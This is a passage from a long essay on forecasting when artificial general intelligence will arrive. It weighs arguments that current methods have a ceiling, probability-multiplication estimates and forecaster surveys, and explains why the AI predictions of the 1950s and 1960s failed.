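In 2026, METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new evaluations useful, which fits Ruthenis's expectation that reinforcement learning would generalise poorly beyond work that is easy to check. The post's statement that models were still about as bad at staying on target as GPT-3.5 had been is harder to defend now that they complete software tasks that take people 12 hours. Ruthenis mostly expected models to succeed on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, so their success there doesn't count against the post. However, Ruthenis conceded that the other predictions might fail if AI solved mathematics as a whole.

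The argument depends largely on the word "fundamental", which nobody in the discussion defined. One commenter, who uses language models for mathematical research, described a gradual change instead. The models of 2022 to 2024 produced fake mathematics and wasted the commenter's time. Claude 3.7 could answer questions about a large set of notes fairly accurately, and Claude 4 could sometimes take an unfinished proof one or two steps further. The commenter compared this to rising image resolution, because the models handled finer and finer distinctions but always failed at some level of detail.

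Ruthenis accepted that this resolution was improving, but objected that it was improving too slowly. Ruthenis also said that, in the limit of infinitely precise resolution, language models would develop the ability to act and innovate on their own. That is a large concession, because a method that would reach AGI with enough resolution has no ceiling below it. The disagreement on this point is therefore about how much more resolution is needed and how quickly it is improving.

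### Arguments from past stalls and from a mechanism

Critics often conflate two arguments. The inductive argument is that AI has stalled before after promising starts, so it will probably stall again. The structural argument is that the current method has a limit, for a reason the critic specifies.

The inductive argument is appealing because the old optimism sounds familiar. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider cited a program that proved geometry theorems about as fast as Brooklyn high-school students, and the US Air Force expected machines to do much militarily significant thinking on their own from about 1980. People then extrapolated from such results much as people now extrapolate from METR's chart.

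But the argument identifies no cause, so it can't be used to predict when AI will stall or at what level. Someone could have made the same argument in 2012 or just before GPT-4, and would have been wrong to predict an imminent stall either time. The argument's strength also depends on whether deep learning shares the feature that made earlier methods stall. Mitchell explains that expert systems failed because the specialists who wrote the rules relied on common sense that they never wrote down. Deep learning doesn't need people to write rules. It may stall because of a different weakness, but a critic would then have to identify that weakness, which would make the argument structural.

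*My AI Predictions for 2027*, another LessWrong post, makes an unusually explicit structural argument, which can be checked. In its thought experiment, a person trying to solve a deep problem must stop every ten seconds to write down one word, and then forgets everything about the problem except the words written so far. The person would have to restart every promising line of thought from the beginning. If language models worked like that, one would expect them to plateau on problems that need long exploration.

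The thought experiment doesn't quite describe how today's large language models work. Nearly all of them are transformers, in which the intermediate results computed at earlier words stay available while the model processes later ones. The restriction is that the final layers can pass their results back to the first layers only through the word the model writes. This limits how many consecutive steps a model can take per word, and developers have partly got around it by letting models write thousands of words of reasoning. Success on very hard mathematics suggests that the remaining restriction is less severe than the thought experiment implies. The argument was specific enough to test, and it has weakened since the post appeared.

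### Replies to the argument

One reply is that a research field, unlike the climber in the fog, can explore several slopes at once. History supports this, but it also shows that an alternative approach can take decades to succeed. Frank Rosenblatt publicly demonstrated the perceptron, an ancestor of today's neural networks, in 1958, so the method that would replace symbolic AI already existed during the first boom. After Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a mathematical critique of perceptrons in 1969, interest in neural networks cooled for more than a decade. The deep-learning boom began in 2012, 54 years after Rosenblatt's demonstration. Marcus complains that the field now neglects symbolic methods in the same way, with nearly all the money going to deep learning.

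A change of method may also be more gradual than the hill metaphor suggests. Ruthenis argued that new technologies tend not to develop from the ones they replace, just as cars did not come from breeding better horses. A commenter responded with the example of a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Participants cut the training time by a factor of 15 through 21 changes to nearly every part of the system, an average speedup of about 14% per change. Enough such changes could turn one method into another without performance getting worse at any step. However, the example only shows people doing the same thing faster, and the critics doubt that small changes add up to a missing ability.

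This reply shows that AGI need not be far away just because current methods have a ceiling. Ruthenis does not claim otherwise, and guessed that the remaining insights would take 5 to 15 years. The reply gives much less support to forecasts that extend the trend line. The growth of one method's performance cannot show when another method will be discovered, so a forecaster who relies on a change of method needs separate evidence about how soon it will come.

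Other defenders of the trend accept that there is a ceiling but say that it may lie above AGI. Paul Armer, whom Dreyfus quoted in 1965, similarly argued that even if machines could not pass some upper bound, there was no evidence that the machines of the day were close to it. For symbolic AI, the bound turned out to be fairly close. Armer's logic was sound and still applies to any critic who shows only that a ceiling exists, but it gives no reason to think that the ceiling is high. To answer it, a critic has to show that AGI needs an ability that the current method can't supply.

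Defenders can also concede that current AI would never reach AGI by itself, and argue that this matters little if it gets good enough to speed up the search for its successor. Ruthenis kept the remaining 20% partly for the possibility that people build something like this out of language models. METR's finding that AI accounts for most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic makes that possibility more plausible than it seemed in early 2025. But a faster search within one paradigm may not find the next one, and METR measured the speed-up on well-specified tasks.

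The last complaint is that some critics don't say what evidence would prove them wrong. This is unfair to Dreyfus, whose areas of activity were specific enough for Go to count against him. It is also unfair to Marcus, who has a bet with Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, about a fixed list of tasks. By Marcus's own count, no AI system had managed more than four of them by the end of 2025. The complaint applies better to the "Bear Case". Asked what would change the prediction, Ruthenis listed developments such as language models producing useful hypotheses in Ruthenis's own research, competent people taking direction from them on business or research, and AI building a huge codebase for a new problem without help. A commenter objected that this amounted to waiting until language models were AGI, and Ruthenis called the objection valid.

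Another commenter defended the list. People once thought that playing chess well or passing a Turing test required general intelligence, but machines did both without it. A critic who wants to avoid that mistake has to choose signs very close to AGI, and will therefore get almost no warning if the ceiling does not exist.

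## Views that accept the trend but not an early date

A person can expect AI to keep improving, see no limit that would stop it short of AGI, and still think AGI is decades away. Much progress may still be needed, too many other things may have to go right in time, or the date may be impossible to forecast.

### Fast progress over a long distance

In 2024 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that eyeballing the rate of improvement suggested AGI by 2026 or 2027, perhaps with a mild delay. The software engineer Steve Newman responded in *AI is Racing Forward*, published in Second Thoughts. He agreed that progress was fast but pointed out that the arrival date also depends on how far there is to go, comparing AI to a speedboat crossing the Pacific Ocean.

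Newman expects a long crossing mainly because people test AI on work it is ready to attempt. Questions that need little outside context and have a clear right answer are convenient for testing, and they are also the easiest to train on. Nobody scores AI on managing a room of eight-year-olds or turning round an underperforming team. Newman imagines a robot that wins Olympic gold in downhill skiing, then in gymnastics, swimming and climbing. It seems about to win the other events too, even though it has never faced an opponent, a teammate or physical contact, and only follows preprogrammed plans.

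Newman also expected the missing abilities to require inventions. OpenAI's o1, which could sustain long chains of reasoning, came from a new training method, not just a bigger model. He doubted that AI could soon make such inventions itself, because leading its own development would require the same creativity and insight it lacked.

One reader objected that several of Newman's examples show a lack of access rather than ability. A model with a team's emails and chat history might diagnose the team's problems quite well. The objection is fair for that example, but it doesn't apply to the tightly plotted novel, because a model already has all the access it needs to write one. Newman's doubts about self-improvement look weaker now that METR attributes most of Anthropic's recent speed-up to AI. The GDPx results, in which no model completed a single law task, fit his view better.

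The speedboat comparison is flawed because it assumes a constant speed, at which an ocean 1,000 times as wide as a lake takes 1,000 times as long to cross. If the distance covered doubles every four months, as METR's time horizons roughly have, the extra width adds only ten doublings, or 40 months. Newman's argument therefore works only if the trend doesn't measure the missing abilities. In that case, the date depends on how many inventions remain. About 18 months separated GPT-4 from o1. If AGI requires one more step of that size, it could be 18 months away, and if it requires five in sequence, it could be seven and a half years away. Nobody knows how many steps remain, and Newman accepts that he has not proved AGI is far off.

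Two forecasters can expect the same benchmark scores next year and still expect AGI decades apart, because they disagree about how much benchmarks reveal about human-level AI. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, this is a crucial difference between Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, who has argued for multi-decade timelines.

### Multiplying the obstacles

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimate the probability at 0.4%, despite a fairly optimistic view of the technology. Both worked in AI, Sanders at OpenAI, and both thought AGI likely in the long run. They wrote the paper for a contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at roughly 10% to 45%.

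Their "transformative AGI" has to do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for less than $25 an hour, and it has to be in use on a large scale by 2043. They list ten conditions, estimate the chance of each one given that the earlier ones hold, and multiply:

P(all) = P(A1) × P(A2 given A1) × P(A3 given A1 and A2) × …

| Condition | Estimate | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
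| AGI can learn faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows enormously | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail it | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| War does not derail it | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% | 0.42% |
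| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% | 0.40% |

Cost is the hardest condition to meet. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that the brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 operations per second and that computer hardware was about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than the brain. They expect hardware to improve by a factor of 100 at most within 15 years. That would still leave it about 1,000 times less cost-efficient, so AGI could meet the condition only if it needed about a thousandth of the brain's computation.

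Moravec's estimate for the brain, 10^14 instructions per second, is at least a million times lower, though the units differ somewhat. If his figure is right, cost would hardly be an obstacle, and setting the probability of that condition to 100% raises the result to 2.5%. Chip production would also become easy, because it is a problem only if AGI needs a great deal of hardware. Setting both probabilities to 100% gives 5.4%, so a different view of the brain alone can multiply the result by almost 14.

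Small shifts across all ten estimates change the result even more. The estimates in the table multiply to the same result as ten steps of about 58% each. Ten steps of 70% would give 2.8%, ten of 80% would give 11%, and ten of 90% would give 35%. The essay describes the probabilities needed for a result above 10% as unreasonably high, but 80% per step would be enough.

The steps are also correlated. Suppose ten steps each have a 50% chance of success when considered alone. If they are independent, all ten succeed about 0.1% of the time. Now suppose AGI is equally likely to be easy or hard, and each step succeeds 90% of the time if AGI is easy and 10% if it is hard. Each step alone still has a 50% chance, but all ten now succeed about 17% of the time.

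Conditional probabilities account for this correctly if the forecaster estimates them well. In the example, the right figures are 50% for the first step, 82% for the second and about 90% for each of the rest, because early successes are evidence that AGI is easy. Estimating them is hard because, at the tenth step, the forecaster must imagine a world in which the first nine have gone well. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they did this, and some of their adjustments lower the odds of AGI, since they think its invention would make war and regulation more likely. Their 46% for chips and power is harder to accept, because it applies to a world that already has robots and AI able to work for less than $25 an hour, where investors would have an enormous incentive to build factories.

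A list of obstacles can also go on indefinitely. Splitting one step into two doesn't change the overall probability if the estimates stay consistent, as when a 60% step becomes two steps of about 77% each. But a forecaster who adds ten more obstacles, and gives AGI a 95% chance of getting past each, cuts the remaining probability by about 40%. The essay concedes that a framework like this is "almost fated to produce low odds", but defends it by saying that the steps are general enough to cover different routes to AGI.

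The figure is low largely because the target is demanding. The two software conditions have a joint probability of 24%, and the conditions on cost, robots, production and world events lower it further. Someone could accept every number in the table and still think there is a fair chance that an expensive AGI, confined to computers, will exist well before 2043.

### Whether anyone can forecast that far ahead

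In *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), the political scientists Fisher and Severini sort people by whether they expect AI to transform society and by how much they trust forecasts.

- Strong "transformationalists", such as Ray Kurzweil, consider the transformation inevitable.
- Weak transformationalists, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, consider it likely, provided that current trends continue and superintelligence is feasible.
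- Weak "skeptics" also make long-range forecasts but expect a different curve. Theodore Modis, who has spent decades fitting S-curves to technologies, thinks Kurzweil has mistaken the middle of an S-curve for an exponential.
- Strong skeptics reject long-range forecasting or give it little weight. The economist Daron Acemoglu, for example, limited his estimate of AI's effects to ten years.

Both kinds of curve have produced bad long-range forecasts. In the 1900s, the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the doubling rate of coal extraction to technology in general, and then to thought, and expected progress to become a vertical line by 2025 at the latest. In 2005, Modis fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected adoption to level off at about 72%, though he called the figure notional. Adoption in the United States is now about 92%.

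These failures support the strong skeptics' caution about forecasts that span decades. They are less relevant to METR's trend, which forecasters usually extend by only a few years. Unpredictability also can't justify a late date. Someone who thinks nobody can forecast technology as far as 2050 has no basis for saying AGI will arrive after 2050, or for putting its chance by 2043 below 1%.

Fisher and Severini argue more broadly that the dispute is mainly about views of history and technological change rather than technical facts. They say anyone who expects AGI has to defend three assumptions that science cannot prove: that non-biological intelligence is possible and people could recognise it, that long-range forecasts are legitimate, and that innovation will outpace the bottlenecks it meets. They cite a 2020 study against the last assumption. It found that research productivity halves about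 every 13 years, so research effort must double over that period to keep progress steady. But someone who expects AGI in 2028 needs innovation to outpace bottlenecks for only a few years, in one field where spending is growing much faster than a doubling every 13 years.

New technical facts seem to change forecasts often, which would be unlikely if such facts mattered little. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) tracks individual forecasters, who generally moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024 and later in 2025. Everyone who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. People's views of history are unlikely to have reversed twice in that time. Sarma and colleagues also trace much of the disagreement to questions that evidence could help answer, such as whether models from training runs costing $10 billion or more will reliably handle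 unfamiliar problems.

Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, working in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed researchers and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at leading AI companies. Differences in technical training can hardly explain that split. Different views of history may not explain it either, because company researchers have a stake in the technology and may have seen unreleased models. The sample is also small, since only 25 of the 182 people invited took part.

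The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel twice, nine months apart, to rate on a ten-point scale how large AI's impact would be by 2040. Of those who answered both times, 15% raised their forecast by more than one point and 11% lowered it by that much, though all of them had lived through the same nine months of AI news. Facts alone evidently do not determine the forecasts, and Fisher and Severini are right that people bring prior beliefs to them. But those beliefs need not be about history. For example, Lifland and Erdil disagree about what benchmark scores mean, and future evidence could show one of them to be wrong.

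### Current forecasts

Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute ask about quite different systems. The Decoder explains that Metaculus's easier question requires a single system to meet all the conditions. The conditions for the harder question, reproduced on Longterm Wiki, include a robot assembling a model car and a two-hour Turing test with judges who try to expose the machine.

| Forecasters | Date of forecast | Definition | Median | Middle 50% |
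|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, easier question | 2026, after 15 May | One system meets the conditions for "weakly general" AI, such as passing a Turing test | September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 |
| Metaculus, harder question | 2026, after 15 May | One system passes the two-hour test and assembles the model car, among other conditions | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 |
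| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in mainly non-physical work, within a cost limit | 2050 | 2039 to 2065 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Same as for the experts | 2047 | Not given |

The panel's dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Without that assumption, the experts' chance of AGI by 2050 would drop from 50% to about 40%, and their median date would fall in the late 2050s.

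Definitions do not explain all of the spread. The median forecast on Metaculus's harder question was April 2030 in February 2025, according to Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly* (2020). It moved to April 2033 a year later and was back in 2030 later in 2026. 80,000 Hours reports that in 2022, before ChatGPT, 33 superforecasters using the same definition gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2048. The Metaculus forecasters in the table's 2026 forecast gave a 25% chance by March 2028, though 80,000 Hours suspects that they are unusually interested in AI.

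The experts on a panel also disagree a great deal, which the panel's median doesn't show. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts comes from differences between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Most of the forecasts were for far less progress than the leaders of AI companies were predicting.

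The panel's late date may also reflect doubts about the trend itself. When the 2026 survey opened, the longest time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. Even at the slower pace of one doubling every seven months, the 2.4 doublings from 1.5 to eight hours would take only until about September 2027. The median expert therefore seems to expect the trend to slow long before AGI arrives.

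## Why the predictions of the 1950s and 1960s failed

People who expect the present trend to end often point to the first AI researchers, some of whom thought machines would match people within a generation. Those forecasts failed, though later writers have often quoted them out of context. The causes of the failure matter for forecasts today because some have since disappeared and others may remain.

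### The forecasts and their outcomes

The most famous predictions come from Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who wrote some of the first AI programs. Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, published a talk that Simon had given to operations researchers in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. It made four predictions for the next ten years:

1. A digital computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing.
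2. A digital computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
3. A digital computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
4. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about the characteristics of programs.

The chess prediction came true almost 30 years late, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. In *The Mechanization of Mathematics*, Beeson counts the theorem prediction as fulfilled in 1996, when a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture. The conjecture holds that three short equations imply all the usual laws of Boolean algebra, the algebra of logic. EQP ran for eight days and found a 15-line proof that had eluded mathematicians. An earlier success, in 1966, met the deadline but was only partial, because the person guiding a proof program had to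 notice that one of its equations settled an open question.

The prediction about music was easier to meet. Beeson thinks programs met Simon's modest standard long before the 1990s, when David Cope's software was imitating Bach and Mozart well enough to fool professors of music. The prediction about psychology is the hardest to judge. Many psychologists did start to describe the mind as a processor of information. Most of their theories are not programs, but the prediction also allowed for "qualitative statements" about programs, which could cover almost anything.

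The talk also contained a broader, undated claim that in a "visible future" machines would handle a range of problems "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote the mathematician Richard Bellman's objection that it is irresponsible to say that machines think, learn and create without explaining what those words mean.

In a study for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down the originals of many other early forecasts. The table lists four of the best known.

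| Forecast | Implied date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1960: machines will be capable of any work a man can do "within twenty years" | 1980 | Not by 1980, and not by 2026 |
| US Air Force study group, cited in 1960: machines alone will do much thinking of military significance, but not before 1980 | 1980 or later | Not by 1980; disputed since |
| I. J. Good, a British mathematician, 1962: intelligent machines will cause an explosion in scientific progress | 1978 | Not by 1978 |
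| Marvin Minsky of MIT, 1967: the problem of creating AI will be "substantially solved" within a generation | 1990s | Not by 2000 |

Muehlhauser doubts that Simon's 1960 forecast was about human-level AI, because Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in many jobs. But comparative advantage only determines which work people would still do. Someone can be worse than a machine at every job and still have a comparative advantage in one. Simon wrote that machines would be technically capable of "any work", and he was wrong about that.

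The Air Force estimate was more cautious than it usually sounds. According to Licklider's *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the group thought it would be 1980 before machines alone could do much thinking or problem solving of military significance, so 1980 was closer to an earliest date than to a deadline. Licklider expected people and computers to work together until then for perhaps 15 years, though he wrote that the figure might be "10 or 500". *Licklider 1960*, a retrospective written 64 years later, expresses doubt that machines alone do such work even now, since people still make the military decisions.

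Good kept revising his estimate of when an "ultraintelligent" machine would be built. In 1970 he put it at about 1994, give or take ten years. That was 16 years later than the date he had guessed eight years earlier, in 1962.

One famous quotation probably doesn't belong in the record of failed predictions. In *Life* magazine, Darrach (1970) quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and Muehlhauser found plain errors in the article, which gives Alan Turing's first name as Ronald.

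### The programs behind the forecasts

The early forecasters' evidence was a handful of programs, all only a few years old, that did things people had thought only humans could do. They had nothing like METR's series of measurements.

Newell, Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw had the Logic Theorist working in 1956. The program searched for proofs in symbolic logic and proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in one chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a work that set out to derive mathematics from logic. By 1960 Herbert Gelernter's program at IBM was proving theorems in plane geometry at about the pace of the Brooklyn high-school students mentioned earlier and, as Licklider notes, making similar errors.

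Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes several more examples from the 1957 talk. One computer designed small electric motors from customers' specifications, another played a fair game of checkers, and another composed music in the style of Palestrina. Another program learned to distinguish the letter O from the letter A. Simon warned his audience that successful examples were "still very few".

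The Logic Theorist's creators began work in 1957 on the General Problem Solver (GPS), which was supposed to be less specialised than the Logic Theorist. National Academies Press' *Allen Newell* credits GPS with setting the pattern for AI research for almost a decade. GPS's main technique was means-ends analysis, which a small puzzle illustrates. A small disc sits on a large disc on peg A, and both have to end up on peg C. Peg B is empty, only one disc may move at a time, and the large disc may never sit on the small one.

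1. Compare the current position with the goal and pick the most important difference. The large disc is on A and should be on C.
2. Find an operation that would remove the difference. Moving the large disc to C would do it.
3. Check whether the rules allow the operation. They don't, because the small disc is in the way, so clearing it becomes a subgoal.
4. Apply the same procedure to the subgoal. The small disc must leave A without blocking C, so it goes to B.
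5. Return to the original goal. Move the large disc to C, compare again, and move the small disc from B to C.

The General Problem Solver could apply the same steps to puzzles, logic and geometry, so "general" seemed a fair description. But before the program could search for a solution, a person had to analyse each problem by expressing it in symbols, listing the permitted operations and specifying which differences each operation could reduce.

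Simon and Newell argued that their programs had begun to solve "ill-structured" problems, so computers would eventually handle executives' decisions too. They called a problem ill-structured if its important variables were words rather than numbers, if its goal was vague, or if nobody had a practical algorithm for solving it. Proving a theorem is ill-structured because there may be no practical algorithm for finding the proof, but its goal is clear and a computer can check every step. Judging the quality of a school system, one of their own examples, has no such goal. They were therefore extrapolating from problems that lacked a practical algorithm to problems that lacked a clear goal. Forecasters risk the same mistake when they extend METR's results on automatically graded software tasks to work that no program can grade.

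### Combinatorial explosion

The Logic Theorist succeeded with a few simple theorems, but its searches quickly became far too slow, as Wolfram Science's *Automated theorem proving* notes. GPS had the same trouble with real problems. If each position offers b choices and a solution takes d steps, a program that examines every possibility has to consider b^d sequences. This exponential growth is called combinatorial explosion.

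A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position. In the table, a turn is one move by one player, and the hypothetical computer examines a million positions a second, far faster than any machine of the 1950s.

| Turns ahead | Positions | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | 0.001 seconds |
| 4 | 1.5 million | 1.5 seconds |
| 6 | 1.8 billion | 31 minutes |
| 8 | 2.3 million million | 26 days |
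| 10 | 2.8 million billion | 87 years |

Looking one more turn ahead takes 35 times the computing power, or about five doublings. If computers double in speed every two years, faster hardware adds only one turn every ten years or so. But a researcher whose program looks four turns ahead in under two seconds might reasonably feel close to ten turns, because ten is only two and a half times as far.

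Researchers knew about the problem and hoped that heuristics, or rules of thumb, would let programs ignore most of the possibilities, as people do. Some shortcuts worked very well. A method now called alpha-beta pruning skips lines of play that cannot affect the choice of move. In the best case, it cuts the ten-turn search to about 105 million positions. Deep Blue combined pruning with special chips that examined about 200 million positions a second, and with chess knowledge that experts had helped encode.

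Deep Blue won at chess by searching an enormous number of positions, and its win did not produce the general intelligence that some early researchers had expected. According to a history of the period that Muehlhauser quotes, they believed that anyone who understood great chess playing would understand the core of human thought. Their larger forecast would have failed even if Deep Blue had won in 1967.

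### Missing common sense

Search can't help if the program lacks the facts it needs, as early work on machine translation showed. In January 1954 Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a system that translated more than 60 Russian sentences into English, using 250 words and six grammar rules. The project's leader suggested that computer translation might be practical in important fields within three to five years.

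The translation researcher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel explained in 1960 why high-quality machine translation was unlikely. In his example, a child called John looks for his toy box and finds it, and the next sentence is "The box was in the pen." A reader knows at once that the pen is a playpen, because a toy box is too big to fit in a writing pen. Neither grammar nor a dictionary provides that fact. A program could store it, but other sentences would depend on other facts, and Bar-Hillel thought the idea of giving a machine a whole encyclopedia of them was absurd.

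The information theorist Claude Shannon wrote in 1963 that first-rate translation would require some notion of what the text meant, and that this "formidable" step might take significant innovation.

After paying for years of research on machine translation, the US government asked the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to assess the results. In 1966 the committee reported that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text and that there was no immediate prospect of it. It also found that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation, and about twice as expensive. According to a standard AI textbook that Muehlhauser quotes, the government then cancelled all its funding for translation projects.

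Bar-Hillel correctly identified the obstacle but wrongly thought it was permanent. Neural networks later picked up much of this background knowledge from huge collections of text, without anyone writing it down fact by fact. Dreyfus made a similar mistake. Still, anyone who trusted Bar-Hillel would have made much better predictions for the next few decades than anyone who trusted the 1954 demonstration.

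### What a single-layer perceptron cannot do

Neural networks were an alternative at the time, but the simple versions had a severe limit. A single-layer perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. It learns by adjusting the weights and the threshold.

A single threshold unit cannot compute exclusive-or, a rule whose output is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The unit's two weights and threshold would have to meet four conditions, one for each pair of input values, and no choice of weights and threshold meets them all.

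| Inputs | Correct output | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ θ |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | w1 > θ |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | w2 > θ |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | w1 + w2 ≤ θ |

Adding the two middle conditions gives w1 + w2 > 2θ. Since θ is zero or more, 2θ is at least θ, so w1 + w2 must exceed θ, but the last row requires that it not exceed θ.

An extra layer lets a network detect when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One unit detects whether at least one input is 1, a second detects whether both are, and an output unit subtracts the second result from the first. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert knew that more layers could compute more. In their 1969 book, they proved limits on simple perceptrons, including some much larger than this example, but they only guessed that networks with many layers would have similar weaknesses. The practical difficulty was training, because researchers had no widely used method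 for adjusting the weights of the inner layers until backpropagation caught on in the 1980s.

The perceptron's limit helps explain why so few people were working on an alternative when symbolic programs stalled. It cannot explain why Simon and Newell's forecasts failed, because their programs did not use perceptrons.

### Slow computers, and the difficulty of seeing

The computers of the time were also far less powerful than today's. Gelernter used an IBM 704, and Muehlhauser cites an estimate that a 2015 smartphone does arithmetic 2.9 million times as fast. In 1961 Minsky doubted that a 704 with more memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas, but he said it was still possible.

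Moravec's later estimate of the brain's computing power suggests that 1950s computers were far too slow for human-level intelligence. He put the brain at about 10^14 instructions per second, and the IBM 704 managed roughly 10^4, so it was too slow by a factor of ten billion. Closing that gap takes 33 doublings, or 50 to 66 years if speed doubles every 18 to 24 months. Counting from 1957, the gap would close between 2007 and 2023. Moravec's figure is very uncertain, but an error of a factor of 1,000 would move these dates by only 15 to 20 years.

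If slow hardware was the main cause, the early failures are weak evidence against AGI now, because that constraint has largely gone. But it was probably not the only cause. A faster IBM 704 would have played better chess, but it would still have lacked everyday facts such as the size of a toy box. Learning such facts from text requires data as well as computing power, and the trillions of words of digital text used to train today's language models did not exist then.

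Vision was also harder than expected. In the summer of 1966, Papert asked a group of MIT students to build a significant part of a visual system, but the work took decades. Shakey, the Stanford Research Institute robot that Darrach imagined exploring the Moon for months, could barely get along a straight corridor, according to one of the histories Muehlhauser consulted.

In 1988 Moravec observed that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills in perception and movement. He explained this pattern, now known as Moravec's paradox, by evolution. Animals have had hundreds of millions of years to evolve good sight and movement, so people do both without noticing how much work their brains do. Abstract reasoning evolved recently, and people find it hard because they are not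 very good at it.

The early programs started with tasks that people find hard. In *This Could Be Important*, Allen Newell says their success seemed to confirm an old belief, going back at least to Aristotle, that reasoning was the glory of human intelligence. On that view, once a machine could prove theorems, the rest should have been easy. Moravec's estimates suggest the rest was harder. An IBM 704 could already prove school geometry theorems, but matching the retina alone would take about a billion instructions per second, 100,000 times what the 704 could do.

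*Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) quotes Simon's 1960 essay as saying that people kept their greatest advantage over machines in flexible problem-solving, flexible use of their senses and hands, and walking over rough ground. Simon had a good idea of which abilities would be hardest to automate but badly underestimated how long automating them would take.

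### The Lighthill report and funding

In 1973 the applied mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for Britain's Science Research Council. He found some value in practical automation and in computer models of the brain. He mainly criticized the work meant to connect the two, especially the building of general-purpose robots. He concluded that no part of the field had produced the major impact its researchers had promised.

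Lighthill blamed combinatorial explosion above all. He argued that programs did well in small artificial settings but broke down when researchers tried to scale them up. The exceptions depended on detailed knowledge of a particular subject, which people had supplied. John McCarthy, who had helped to found the field, replied that AI researchers had known about the explosion from the beginning and that Lighthill had overlooked the study of problem-solving as a subject in its own right. McCarthy was right that researchers already knew about the problem, but they had not found a general solution.

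The British government then ended support for AI research at all but two universities, according to the textbook account that Muehlhauser quotes. In the United States, Congress had pressed the Defense Department to fund research with a direct military purpose, and the department's research agency, DARPA, cut its AI funding around the same time.

Accounts differ on how severe the first AI winter was. Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher who later wrote a history of the field, thought that promising applications had sustained overall funding, and he described roughly 1975 to 1985 as "boomtimes". The engineer Danny Hillis remembered MIT's AI laboratory growing explosively in 1974. Conditions therefore varied a good deal within the period usually given for the winter. The funding cuts came too late to explain why Simon and Newell's ten-year predictions failed, since their deadline had passed in 1967.

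### How many people believed the forecasts

Muehlhauser's reading suggests that the extreme early forecasts came from a few prominent people who did not persuade everyone else. Most early AI papers said nothing about when human-level AI would arrive. Of the 65 published forecasts he examined, only five came from the first generation of AI scientists. He is tentative about what the other scientists thought, since optimists may have been more likely to publish a date.

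Some well-informed people openly doubted the predictions. At a panel discussion in 1961, McCarthy told John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs and later chaired ALPAC, that Pierce's picture of computing was almost completely false. Pierce answered that he was "not at all converted". When Minsky offered some bets about what an IBM 704 would eventually do, Pierce asked how long he would have to wait. Shannon, who had attended the Dartmouth workshop, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* includes a chess specialist's recollection of reading articles about the program behind the chess prediction and laughing.

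The earliest survey, from 1972, covered 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. About 27% expected machines with adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years. The largest group therefore expected them after 2022, a forecast that has not been proved wrong, but more than half of the sample named an earlier date. The survey can't show what researchers believed in 1957, because by 1972 many had already seen the early programs stall.

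Muehlhauser guesses that if he had spent fewer than 15 hours on the question at the time, reading and talking mostly to the optimists, he might well have believed them. With more than 40 hours of serious study, he thinks he would probably have ended up closer to the views of Shannon and Pierce. He admits he can't be sure, because nobody can now read the early critics without knowing how the next 50 years went.

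## Why expert systems and driverless cars fell short of their forecasts

Simon and Newell extrapolated from a few laboratory programs that did no useful work. The failed forecasts for expert systems, driverless cars and AI for reading medical scans are harder for optimists to dismiss, because in each case the technology worked, often well enough to sell.

### Expert systems

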